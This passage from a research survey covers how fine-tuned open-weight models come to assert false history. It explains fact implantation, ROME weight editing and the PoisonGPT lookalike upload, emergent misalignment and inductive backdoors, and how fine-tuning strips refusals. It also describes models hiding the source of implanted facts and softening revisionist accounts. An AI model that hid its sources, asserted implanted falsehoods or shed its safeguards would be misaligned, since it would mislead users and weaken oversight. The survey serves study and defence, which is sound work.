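A derivative can also take its false facts from the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Each document came after a tag that stated its false fact, so the model learned to write as though the tag's contents were true. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked the model ordinary questions. They counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the false fact without naming the prompt as its source.

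The original model met this standard on 9% of simple questions, because its answers nearly always gave the source of the fact. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, or about ten points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. Some of the trained model's answers cited invented authorities in support of the fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed similar trends.

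The belief was shallower than in models trained on a single fact. The model often dropped it when the user objected, and it believed false facts from public datasets less often than those from the generator that produced the training facts. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, penalising any mention of the prompt. This raised the rate of belief, but they caution that the model may only have learned not to name its source.

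The method is intended for research, not for deployed models. If someone did publish a derivative made with it, the weights would not have to contain any particular false account of history, because whoever ran the model would supply one in the standing instructions and could replace it at any time. A reviewer who tested the model without those instructions could see normal answers.

### Direct editing of a stored fact

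Training on documents changes a model's weights through many small updates, while model editing tries to replace a fact with one calculated change to the weights that store it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the well-known rank-one model editing (ROME) method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They scrambled the internal numbers representing the subject of the sentence, then restored them at one location after another to see where this brought back the right answer. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a particularly strong effect.

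Each of these layers contains a matrix W that turns an input vector into an output vector. ROME treats the matrix as a lookup table. The input, or key, k stands for a subject such as "the first man on the Moon", and the output, or value, v carries what the model retrieves about that subject. To insert a new fact, ROME finds the key k_* of the subject and searches for a value v_* that leads the model to the desired answer. It then replaces W with

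$$W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where C is a matrix that summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k_* gives Wk_* + (v_* − Wk_*), which equals v_*, so the subject now retrieves the new answer. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k_*)ᵀk, which is small for keys that have little in common with k_*.

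ROME's correction is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA correction BA. LoRA finds the column and row by training on examples, whereas ROME calculates them from the formula once it has v_*.

#### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security used ROME to show how an altered model could spread. Its staff edited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. The company reported that the edit changed the model's accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic language.

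That small difference is to be expected. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million numbers, which is roughly 1% of the model. ToxiGen also has nothing to do with spaceflight, and even a broad test of general knowledge would miss an edit to one fact unless a question concerned that fact.

#### The limits of editing

Asking a model one direct question is a weak test of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) later tested whether editing methods also changed the facts that follow from the edited one, and found that they often did not. For example, a model edited to say that Gagarin was the first man on the Moon should also say that the first man on the Moon was a Soviet citizen and that Apollo 11 did not make the first crewed landing, but it may still describe Apollo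 11 correctly. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that editing can also damage unrelated skills, especially as edits accumulate.

Slocum and colleagues tried a newer method, AlphaEdit, on their 24 false facts. AlphaEdit builds on ROME but limits each edit to changes that should not alter the model's output on a large body of reference text. The researchers split each false story into single statements and entered each statement as a separate edit. The method did poorly on every kind of test. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a story without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help.

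It is difficult to fit enough context into a single edit. The Kansas story, for example, includes the claim that an amendment passed by 52% to 48%. The model can't connect this claim with the others unless the edit includes the words "Kansas", "2022" and "abortion". But if it does, the key represents information from the whole sentence up to that point, not just the subject.

Editing is therefore better suited to swapping a name in a well-known statement, as Mithril Security did, than to making a model give a coherent false account of an event. A user who asks a follow-up question has a fair chance of getting an answer that contradicts the edited claim.

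### Narrow training that spreads

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow coding task also changed its answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They trained the model on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis and praised them, although the training data contained no material on the Nazis.

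In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance. For each field, they trained GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong ones caused slightly more than the obviously wrong ones.

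They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the altered models suppressed them. This suggests how the effect spreads. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from many kinds of speaker. Training on thousands of wrong answers could change the model's response to each question separately, but it seems easier to shift the model towards the kind of speaker who gives bad advice, which also affects its answers on other subjects.

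Training the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment, so a developer who notices the problem in their derivative can fix it with little extra training.

#### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that fine-tuning can lead a model to give false history without malicious intent. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, like those in nineteenth-century books. It then answered questions unrelated to birds as though it were living in that century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

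In another experiment, the training data consisted of 90 details about a person's life, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and fitted many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

The "inductive backdoors" of the title are triggers that the model infers from its training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the later films. In the first film, released in 1984, the character is a killer. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, although no training example had shown it doing so.

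These results show a limit of checking training data to keep false history out of a model. A filter that looks for false statements about the past would find nothing to remove, because a list of old bird names contains no claims about the telegraph and a fondness for Wagner is not a historical error.

Fine-tuning can also be meant to shift a model to another period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an attempt to make GPT-4o-mini write like an early twentieth-century author by training it on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, built to estimate when a text was written, dated the new prose to nearly the same range of years as genuine passages. The researchers consider this test rather insensitive because the second model had learned only to predict dates, not to spot anachronisms. Such a derivative would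 be useful to a novelist, but it might answer factual questions with what people believed in 1910.

Political opinions spread in a similar way, but they seem to affect a model's answers less as questions move further from the training material. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports this pattern in a model trained on liberal or conservative conversations, though the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. A derivative trained on partisan commentary might therefore give slanted accounts of recent controversies but mostly unchanged accounts of ancient history.

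#### Results on open-weight models

Many of the best-known results come from OpenAI's closed models, which researchers fine-tuned through the company or, in Wang and colleagues' case, inside it. Open-weight models have behaved less consistently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests 12 of them, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on the insecure-code data. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that Qwen3-235B became less aligned after the same kind of training, as did the larger Qwen3.5-397B.

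In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on narrow data such as risky financial advice and found broad misalignment. In most cases, the better a model learned the data, the more misaligned it became, so size isn't the only factor.

They also trained on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the answer with the most votes or the one users had marked down most. The badly rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highly rated ones also caused some. Good chemistry answers don't teach a model to give bad advice, so part of the change may come from the model losing its earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues had seen broad misalignment from human-written data only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly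 misaligned, so the question remains open.

The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the parent model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code training to snapshots from different points in pretraining. Some snapshots became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining progressed. A developer who found no side effects when fine-tuning one release therefore could not assume that the next would behave the same way.

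These open-weight experiments tested mainly for malicious, unethical or otherwise misaligned answers, so they are weak evidence about how often such models misstate history. But they show that a developer can't predict the side effects of fine-tuning from the training data alone.

### Invented facts after ordinary fine-tuning

Even training on true, harmless facts can make a model less accurate, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 a large set of factual questions and sorted the questions by whether the model could already answer them. Then they fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unfamiliar facts.

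The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it made more mistakes on questions about facts it had known before, and the increase was roughly proportional to the number of unfamiliar examples it had learned. Stopping the training before the model had learned most of these examples prevented much of the increase.

One likely explanation is that the examples teach the model a habit as well as facts. If the model has no information about an obscure treaty, and training still rewards it for giving the treaty's year rather than saying "I don't know", it becomes more likely to give a year whenever someone asks for one. A user who later asks about a different treaty then gets a guess stated just as confidently.

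This may explain some of the errors in Perplexity's R1 1776, which was trained to give full answers on subjects such as Chinese dissidents, about whom the original model may have known few details. An ordinary company chatbot has the same risk, because most of the product information it has to learn is new to the model.

Newer experiments suggest that the damage can go beyond individual answers. Sutradhar and Roger asked models to classify 24 real and 24 fictional entities as real or fictional. The fictional ones included famous names, like Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, like the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model given its false facts in the prompt kept most of it. All the models scored about as well as the original on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics,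 so those tests would not have revealed the problem. A model that treats an invented river as real may well do the same with an invented battle.

Training that has nothing to do with facts can also make a model less truthful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a repetition of the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o in which misaligned answers rose by 19.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and by 23.1 points on questions about deception.

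### Intent, cost and visibility

| Route | Usual intent | What it requires | What a tester may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that assert a false fact | Deliberate, but also possible by accident | Thousands of documents and a training run | The same false account in many contexts |
| Direct editing | Deliberate | No training documents, only a calculated change to a few weight matrices | A false answer to a direct question and true answers to related ones |
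| Narrow training that spreads | Usually accidental | From under a hundred examples to several thousand | Strange answers on many subjects |
| Training on unfamiliar facts | Accidental | Nothing beyond the fine-tuning itself | Scattered errors with no common theme |

None of these routes is expensive. Slocum and colleagues estimate that writing 40,000 documents for one fact costs about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with another, not counting the training run. Someone who already has suitable text doesn't need synthetic documents. The developers of CKIP-Llama-2-7b, for example, probably gave it false facts at no extra cost by reusing mainland Chinese data.

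In its simplest form, training on synthetic documents can make a model bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. One model, trained on false reports about the drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug in reply to a question about careers in health policy. Models also often mentioned the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, apparently because the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary text does. Slocum and colleagues reduced the unprompted mentions, partly by mixing in ordinary web pages, but did not eliminate them.

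Unless the model states the false fact unprompted, a tester has to ask about the right event to find it. Most of the model's other answers may be unchanged, and history has too many events to check them all. The side effects of narrow training are easier to find because questions on many subjects can reveal them. Those questions have to go beyond the subject of the training, since a chatbot trained on bird names, for example, may pass every test about birds.

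Invented facts are the hardest to attribute to fine-tuning, because every model makes some errors of this kind. A tester has to ask the derivative and its parent the same questions to see whether fine-tuning has made these errors more frequent. With open weights, anyone who has both models can do this, and can also compare the probabilities they assign to each answer. If the probability of the correct month, "May", has fallen from 0.9 in the parent to 0.7 in the derivative, both models will still usually answer correctly, but the log-odds have fallen by about 1.3.

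## Why refusal training gives little protection

Refusal training can keep a derivative from writing false history only if the parent model refused such requests and the refusals survive fine-tuning. Tests suggest that recent models refuse few requests for revisionist history. Experiments since 2023 also show that a little further training can remove a model's refusals.

### How models answer requests for revisionist history

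Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, built the HistoricalMisinfo dataset from 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. They wrote two accounts of each event, a factual one based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one based on a documented distortion by a government or political movement. One event is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union. The factual account includes the contaminated and evacuated villages. In the revisionist account, the explosion was a small industrial accident and the reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies.

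A language model wrote 11 kinds of request about each event, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a fact check, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a social media post. The researchers gave the 5,500 prompts to five medium-sized models. They then repeated the test with prompts in the same formats that pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking for a post that defends a country against "false accusations". Three other language models compared every answer with the two accounts, and the majority decided whether it counted as factual.

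| Model | Weights | Non-factual answers, neutral request | Non-factual answers, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | Closed | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Closed | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Open | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Open | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The models were tested as their developers released them. On this test, someone who wanted an open-weight model to write revisionist history would gain very little by removing its refusals first, because only 3% to 6% of the answers were still factual. The closed models did somewhat better, but five models of different sizes are too few to show that closed weights were the reason.

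The last column only approximates the share of requests that the models fulfilled. The judges were told to pass an answer only if it conveyed the substance of the factual account, so a bare refusal would presumably have failed too. Ortu and colleagues report that the models overwhelmingly complied instead of refusing or correcting the user, but they give no separate count of refusals. Some compliance was also harmless. One format asks for a paragraph on each side of a disputed claim, and a model that writes both for a school debate hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

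The judges disagreed about some models. For GPT-4.1-mini, two of them put the rate under revisionist prompts at about 72% and the third at 90%. All three still found a very large increase for every model.

### Why most of the failures were softened accounts

The judges also scored each non-factual answer to a neutral prompt on a scale from 1 to 4. An answer scored 1 if it presented the revisionist account as the truth, 2 if it left out or softened the worst facts, 3 if it treated both accounts as equally valid, and 4 if it was mostly right with minor faults.

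Outright endorsement was rare, at 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers and 4.2% of Mistral's. Since about a third of Mistral's answers were non-factual, endorsements made up roughly 1.3% of all its answers. Softening was much more common, at 54.5% of non-factual answers from GPT-4.1-mini, 49.2% from the DeepSeek model and 44.3% from Mistral. Grok-3-mini more often gave both accounts equal weight.

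Ortu and colleagues illustrate softening with a genocide called "population displacement during conflict" and a state-caused famine called "agricultural difficulties". A reader who doesn't already know about the event has no reason to doubt either phrase.

The requested format greatly affected how many non-factual answers the models gave. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most, while fact checks, textbook chapters and structured records produced the fewest. A 280-character post has little room for detail, and a commemorative speech is expected to be tactful, whereas the structured record has a field for the number of casualties. This suggests that the models often had the relevant facts but omitted them when the format did not require them.

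Refusal training can do little about these answers. A museum's request for an 80-word label is legitimate, and a model that declined it would be less useful and no more accurate. The problem is what the answer leaves out, so fixing it would require training the model on what an adequate label contains.

Some of the non-factual answers were ordinary fabrications, not revisionism. One neutral prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming Kyshtym. The model described a burst dam that swept away villages, with an exact date and a river. No government promotes that story. The rates of non-factual answers under neutral prompts include an unknown number of similar fabrications.

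Invention and thin documentation may also explain part of the variation between countries. Seven countries supply 84% of the events:

| Country | Events | Non-factual answers to neutral requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 50 | 38.4% |
| North Korea | 40 | 22.1% |
| Philippines | 30 | 19.9% |
| China | 100 | 17.8% |
| Japan | 50 | 15.6% |
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 76 | 12.2% |
| Germany | 75 | 11.4% |

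The models handled German and Soviet history comparatively well, even though governments and political movements have distorted both on a huge scale. Ortu and colleagues suggest that training data contain many consistent accounts of events such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, and sometimes explicit rebuttals of the false versions. Much less has been written in English about Guinea under Ahmed Sékou Touré. The rates for countries with only one or two events are unreliable. Iran's rate, the highest at 52.7%, is based on one event.

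#### Limits of the test

No professional historian helped write the paired accounts or judge the answers. The researchers chose the events themselves, relied mostly on English-language or Western scholarship, and drew more than half of the events from the Cold War. If a factual account leaves out something important, the omission affects every score for that event.

Five people independently checked a sample of 30 answers. Their agreement with one another was 0.56, where 1 is full agreement, close to the agreement among Meta's annotators on which of two answers was more helpful. The majority of the model judges matched the human majority 86% of the time, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Agreement on the four-point score was weaker, with the model judges choosing exactly the same score in 59% of cases, so the split between softening and false balance is less certain than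 the split between factual and non-factual answers.

The test included no Llama model and did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning, so it gives no direct figure for Llama 2 or its derivatives.

### Holocaust denial and antisemitism

Holocaust denial is probably the form of revisionism that developers are most likely to have trained their models to refuse. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, included it in a test of 17 open-weight models, reported in *The Safety Divide*. The researchers gave every model each of ten prompts ten times. A request for material denying the Holocaust produced harmful content in 14% of cases. That is far below the rates in HistoricalMisinfo, although the models and the scoring were different. None of the open-weight models tried to refuse a prompt built around an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

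The 14% figure is rough. ADL looked for harmful content by searching for keywords such as "kill", "murder" and "racist", with some human review. This search could flag an accurate answer about the Holocaust, which is likely to contain the word "murder", and miss a polished denial, which may contain none of the keywords. ADL calls the work exploratory and acknowledges that its method can misread context.

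ADL's overall score also rewarded refusal itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 out of 1, partly because it refused almost every prompt, and ADL left it out of most of the final results for that reason. ADL argues that a safe model should engage with users and redirect them as well as refuse.

JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) criticises the test for a different reason. Some of the prompts were long and contrived, including one in which the user's grandmother would die unless the model explained an antisemitic stereotype. Such prompts show that a determined user can get past a refusal, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use. The prompts in HistoricalMisinfo are more natural, since people with strong political views do ask for patriotic speeches.

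ADL's results for Llama vary from test to test. In *The Safety Divide*, Llama-3.1 produced the least harmful content of the open-weight models, at 5%. In an earlier study, summarised in Jewish Virtual Library's *ADL Report* (2025), Llama showed more anti-Jewish and anti-Israel bias than the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A model can decline openly hateful requests and still give biased answers to questions that don't trigger a refusal. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* reports a larger ADL test of more than 25,000 chats, which found gaps in all six models, including Llama and DeepSeek.

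According to ABC News' *AI could help spread false information on Holocaust, UNESCO report warns*, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, warned in June 2024 that it expected false claims about the Holocaust to come both from people who deny it on purpose and from flaws in AI programs. IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* also notes that models can invent false content about the Holocaust inadvertently. Refusal training is aimed at deliberate denial and does nothing to stop a model from making up a detail when a pupil asks a sincere question.

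### How refusals wear off

The best-known measurements of how fine-tuning affects refusals are from 2023, when Llama 2 was new. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on several kinds of data. They gave the model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, based on uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as writing malware and committing fraud. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share rated 5.

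| Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples, smallest set | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Openly harmful examples, largest set | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Examples with no openly harmful content, written to weaken refusals | 0% | up to 72.1% |
| Harmless general instructions and answers | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless general collection | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Harmless questions and answers about images | 0% | 18.8% |

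The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. A rate of 0.3% is one answer in 330.

The first three rows describe deliberate attacks. Even the largest harmful set had no more than a hundred examples, while Meta collected more than a million human comparisons to train its chat models. The altered model also answered harmful instructions unlike those in its training. None of the automatic filters the researchers tried flagged the examples written to look innocent. This matters mainly to companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, because people can usually fine-tune open weights without passing any filter.

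The fine-tuning in the last three rows was not intended to weaken the model's refusals. Dolly, a collection of ordinary tasks, is among the training data that Global Voices lists for Taiwan's CKIP chatbot. After training on Dolly, the model gave the worst kind of answer to about one harmful instruction in eight, up from about one in 170. Most of its safety training evidently still worked, so ordinary fine-tuning is better described as weakening refusals than as removing them. But the maker of a derivative would not notice the change without testing for it, and might assume that Meta's safeguards were intact.

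Makers who want to keep a model's refusals can reduce the loss by mixing examples of safe refusals into the fine-tuning data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data alone, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding safe examples limited the rate to about 20%, and quadrupling their number brought no further improvement.

These figures come from models that are now three years old, but a more recent test gives little sign that newer models hold up better. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of all of them. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

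### The first few words of an answer

The most likely reason so little training has such a large effect is that refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that 96.1% of the Llama 2 chat model's answers to harmful instructions opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To see what safety training had changed, they compared the chat model with the base model it came from. They gave both models the same harmful instructions together with the same harmful answers, and at each position in the answer they measured how far the two models' predictions of the next token differed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

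$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here x is the instruction, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum is over every possible next token v. If the models make identical predictions, D_k is zero.

Suppose that only two continuations are possible at the first position, a refusal and an ordinary answer. If the chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.2. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the two models might give the most likely next word probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65, for a divergence of about 0.005. These numbers are invented, but measurements on Llama 2 and Google's Gemma showed a similar pattern, with high divergence over the first few tokens and much lower divergence after them.

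Base Llama 2, which had received no safety training, also became far safer when its answer started with a refusal. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, but to only 2.1% when the researchers supplied the opening words "I apologize, but I cannot". People who begin a sentence that way rarely go on to help, and the model had learned this from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore succeed on most tests by teaching a model a few opening phrases.

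The usual training procedure doesn't teach a chat model to do more than open with a refusal. Annotators don't write example answers that start with harmful advice and then break off. In the later stage, a reward model scores answers that the chat model itself has produced. Once those answers reliably open with a refusal, they are almost never harmful, so the reward model rarely penalises harmful text later in an answer.

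Fine-tuning then has its largest effect where the protection is weakest, in the first few words of the answer. A chat model gives a very low probability to any opening that doesn't refuse a harmful request, so training it to comply makes the largest corrections there. Qi, Panda and colleagues found this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Its predictions changed most at the start of the answer, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a handful of updates.

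On this account, neither safety training nor fine-tuning changes much of what the model knows. Safety training teaches the model to withhold information, as DeepSeek's training did with R1, and fine-tuning makes that information available again.

Removing a model's refusals does not by itself remove correct historical facts, such as the date of a treaty or the number of people who died in a famine, so the derivative should answer many neutral questions about history much as its parent did. To make it assert something false unprompted, someone still has to add the falsehood by one of the routes already described.

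Training that acts on the first few tokens of a response cannot stop a model from softening an account, because a label that omits the evacuated villages at Kyshtym can open with exactly the same words as one that includes them.

#### Later corrections to the explanation

Researchers still accept the basic pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established, though it cites earlier work and does not test the pattern on a range of new models. In its design, a model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The effect of safety training in that model was spread over the whole assessment and was strongest near the decision. Shallowness therefore appears to result from how developers usually train models, and to be changeable.

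*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity can still reveal that its answer is harmful well after the opening words. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at points within an answer and examined the internal activity there. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart at these markers, and became easier to tell apart the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. The model apparently keeps the information it would need to stop, but its usual training does not lead it to use that information. Some defences designed to resist tampering try to build on this finding.

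Neither correction makes much difference to someone making a derivative. They can change the weights, so they can also train against a deeper safeguard, though it is not yet known how much more work that takes.

### How many models have lost their refusals

Removing refusals used to require some expertise, but software now lets people with none do it in minutes. Several groups have counted the resulting models, and their figures measure different things.

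| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models without refusals among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Hugging Face repositories, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| NPR, from Hugging Face's listings | Models altered by one common method, May 2026 | More than 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
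| The maker of one removal tool, to the Financial Times | Models made with that tool | More than 3,500, with 13 million downloads |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with tags that indicate removed safeguards, July 2026 | More than 6,500 |

NPR's figure appears in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The Financial Times report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, attributes its numbers to the toolmaker, who has an interest in large ones. The most recent count is in Stokel-Walker's (2026) *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* and depends on how uploaders label their work.

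The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a language model to sort the repositories, and the 8,164 copies it counted are compressed versions of altered models that already existed. These copies run on ordinary computers and stay available if the original disappears, which makes any platform rule harder to enforce.

Download counts are harder to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which would total about 179 million. The tenth most downloaded model alone had about 2.6 million, so a typical model had far fewer than the average. One person or automated system can also download a model many times.

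Llama is a frequent starting point. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found its design in 2,820 of the 11,598 models, more than twice as many as the next most common design. In later data from 10a Labs, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the altered models. Qwen's growing share matters for answers about history because removing refusals would not necessarily remove the state-aligned framing that researchers found in recent Qwen models. A user may assume that a model labeled "uncensored" is neutral when it has only stopped declining requests.

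None of these counts measures how altered models answer questions about the past. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, mainly because of hacking, fraud or malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. Propaganda is not among its main categories, perhaps because propagandists have little need for an altered model.

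### Legitimate reasons for removing refusals

People also remove refusals because the refusals get in the way of lawful work. NPR reports that users have complained about the big chatbots declining innocuous requests, as Llama 2 sometimes did.

Security research is another reason to remove refusals. A company that tests its defences against hackers needs a model that will imitate a hacker. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security firm Alice, told NPR that models without refusals help to catch criminals, and a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre said that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that a company now sells access to such models, arguing that defenders must be able to reproduce harmful behaviour. Some security firms find these models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model. A critic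 of the service expects people to use it for harm.

The toolmaker who spoke to the Financial Times also objects to refusals on political grounds. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable for a model to say, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". His argument is strongest where refusals serve a government, as DeepSeek R1's did before Perplexity retrained it.

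Historical work often requires material that a cautious model will refuse to write. A teacher might ask for the main arguments of Holocaust deniers so that a class can rebut them, and a denier might ask for the same arguments to publish them. The two requests can be worded identically, so a model trained to refuse one will also refuse the other.

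## Training methods meant to survive tampering

Refusal training isn't designed to withstand further training. A little fine-tuning undoes it because it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for building safeguards that are harder to remove. No safeguard can be permanent, since anyone with enough data and computing power can retrain any model. These methods aim to make removal slow or expensive enough to deter people, without making the model worse at other tasks.

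### The aim as an optimisation problem

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, express this aim as a single quantity that the developer tries to minimise before release:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\Phi))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\Phi)$$

- Φ stands for the weights that the developer will release.
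- a is a simulated attack, such as 64 steps of fine-tuning on harmful text, and a(Φ) stands for the weights after that attack.
- A is the set of attacks that the developer simulates, and 𝔼 is the average over attacks drawn from it.
- L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the attacked model is still safe.
- L_retain is low if the released model still handles ordinary text well.
- The two λs are numbers that set how much each part counts.

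Without the second part, the developer could satisfy the first by replacing the weights with random numbers, which would make the model safe but useless.

L_retain applies only to the weights before the attack. A developer has no reason to care if an attacker ends up with a poor model, but an innocent user whose fine-tuning data happens to contain some of the restricted material can end up with one too.

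### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. They applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, mainly to restrict expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For each subject the procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model's internal activations for hazardous text towards random values. Fine-tuning easily removes this safeguard if the developer stops here.
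2. The training program plays the attacker and fine-tunes the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps.
3. At points along the way, it measures L_TR and works out which changes to the weights would lower it.
4. It returns to the weights from before the attack and applies those changes there, along with changes that lower L_retain.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a total of 750 times.

Step 4 uses an approximation because an exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affects the result through all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can apply the correction calculated for the attacked weights to the original ones.

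An obvious choice for L_TR is the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, which rewards the developer when harmful text is hard to predict. In the researchers' tests, this raised the attacker's loss only for the first few steps, after which it fell again. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

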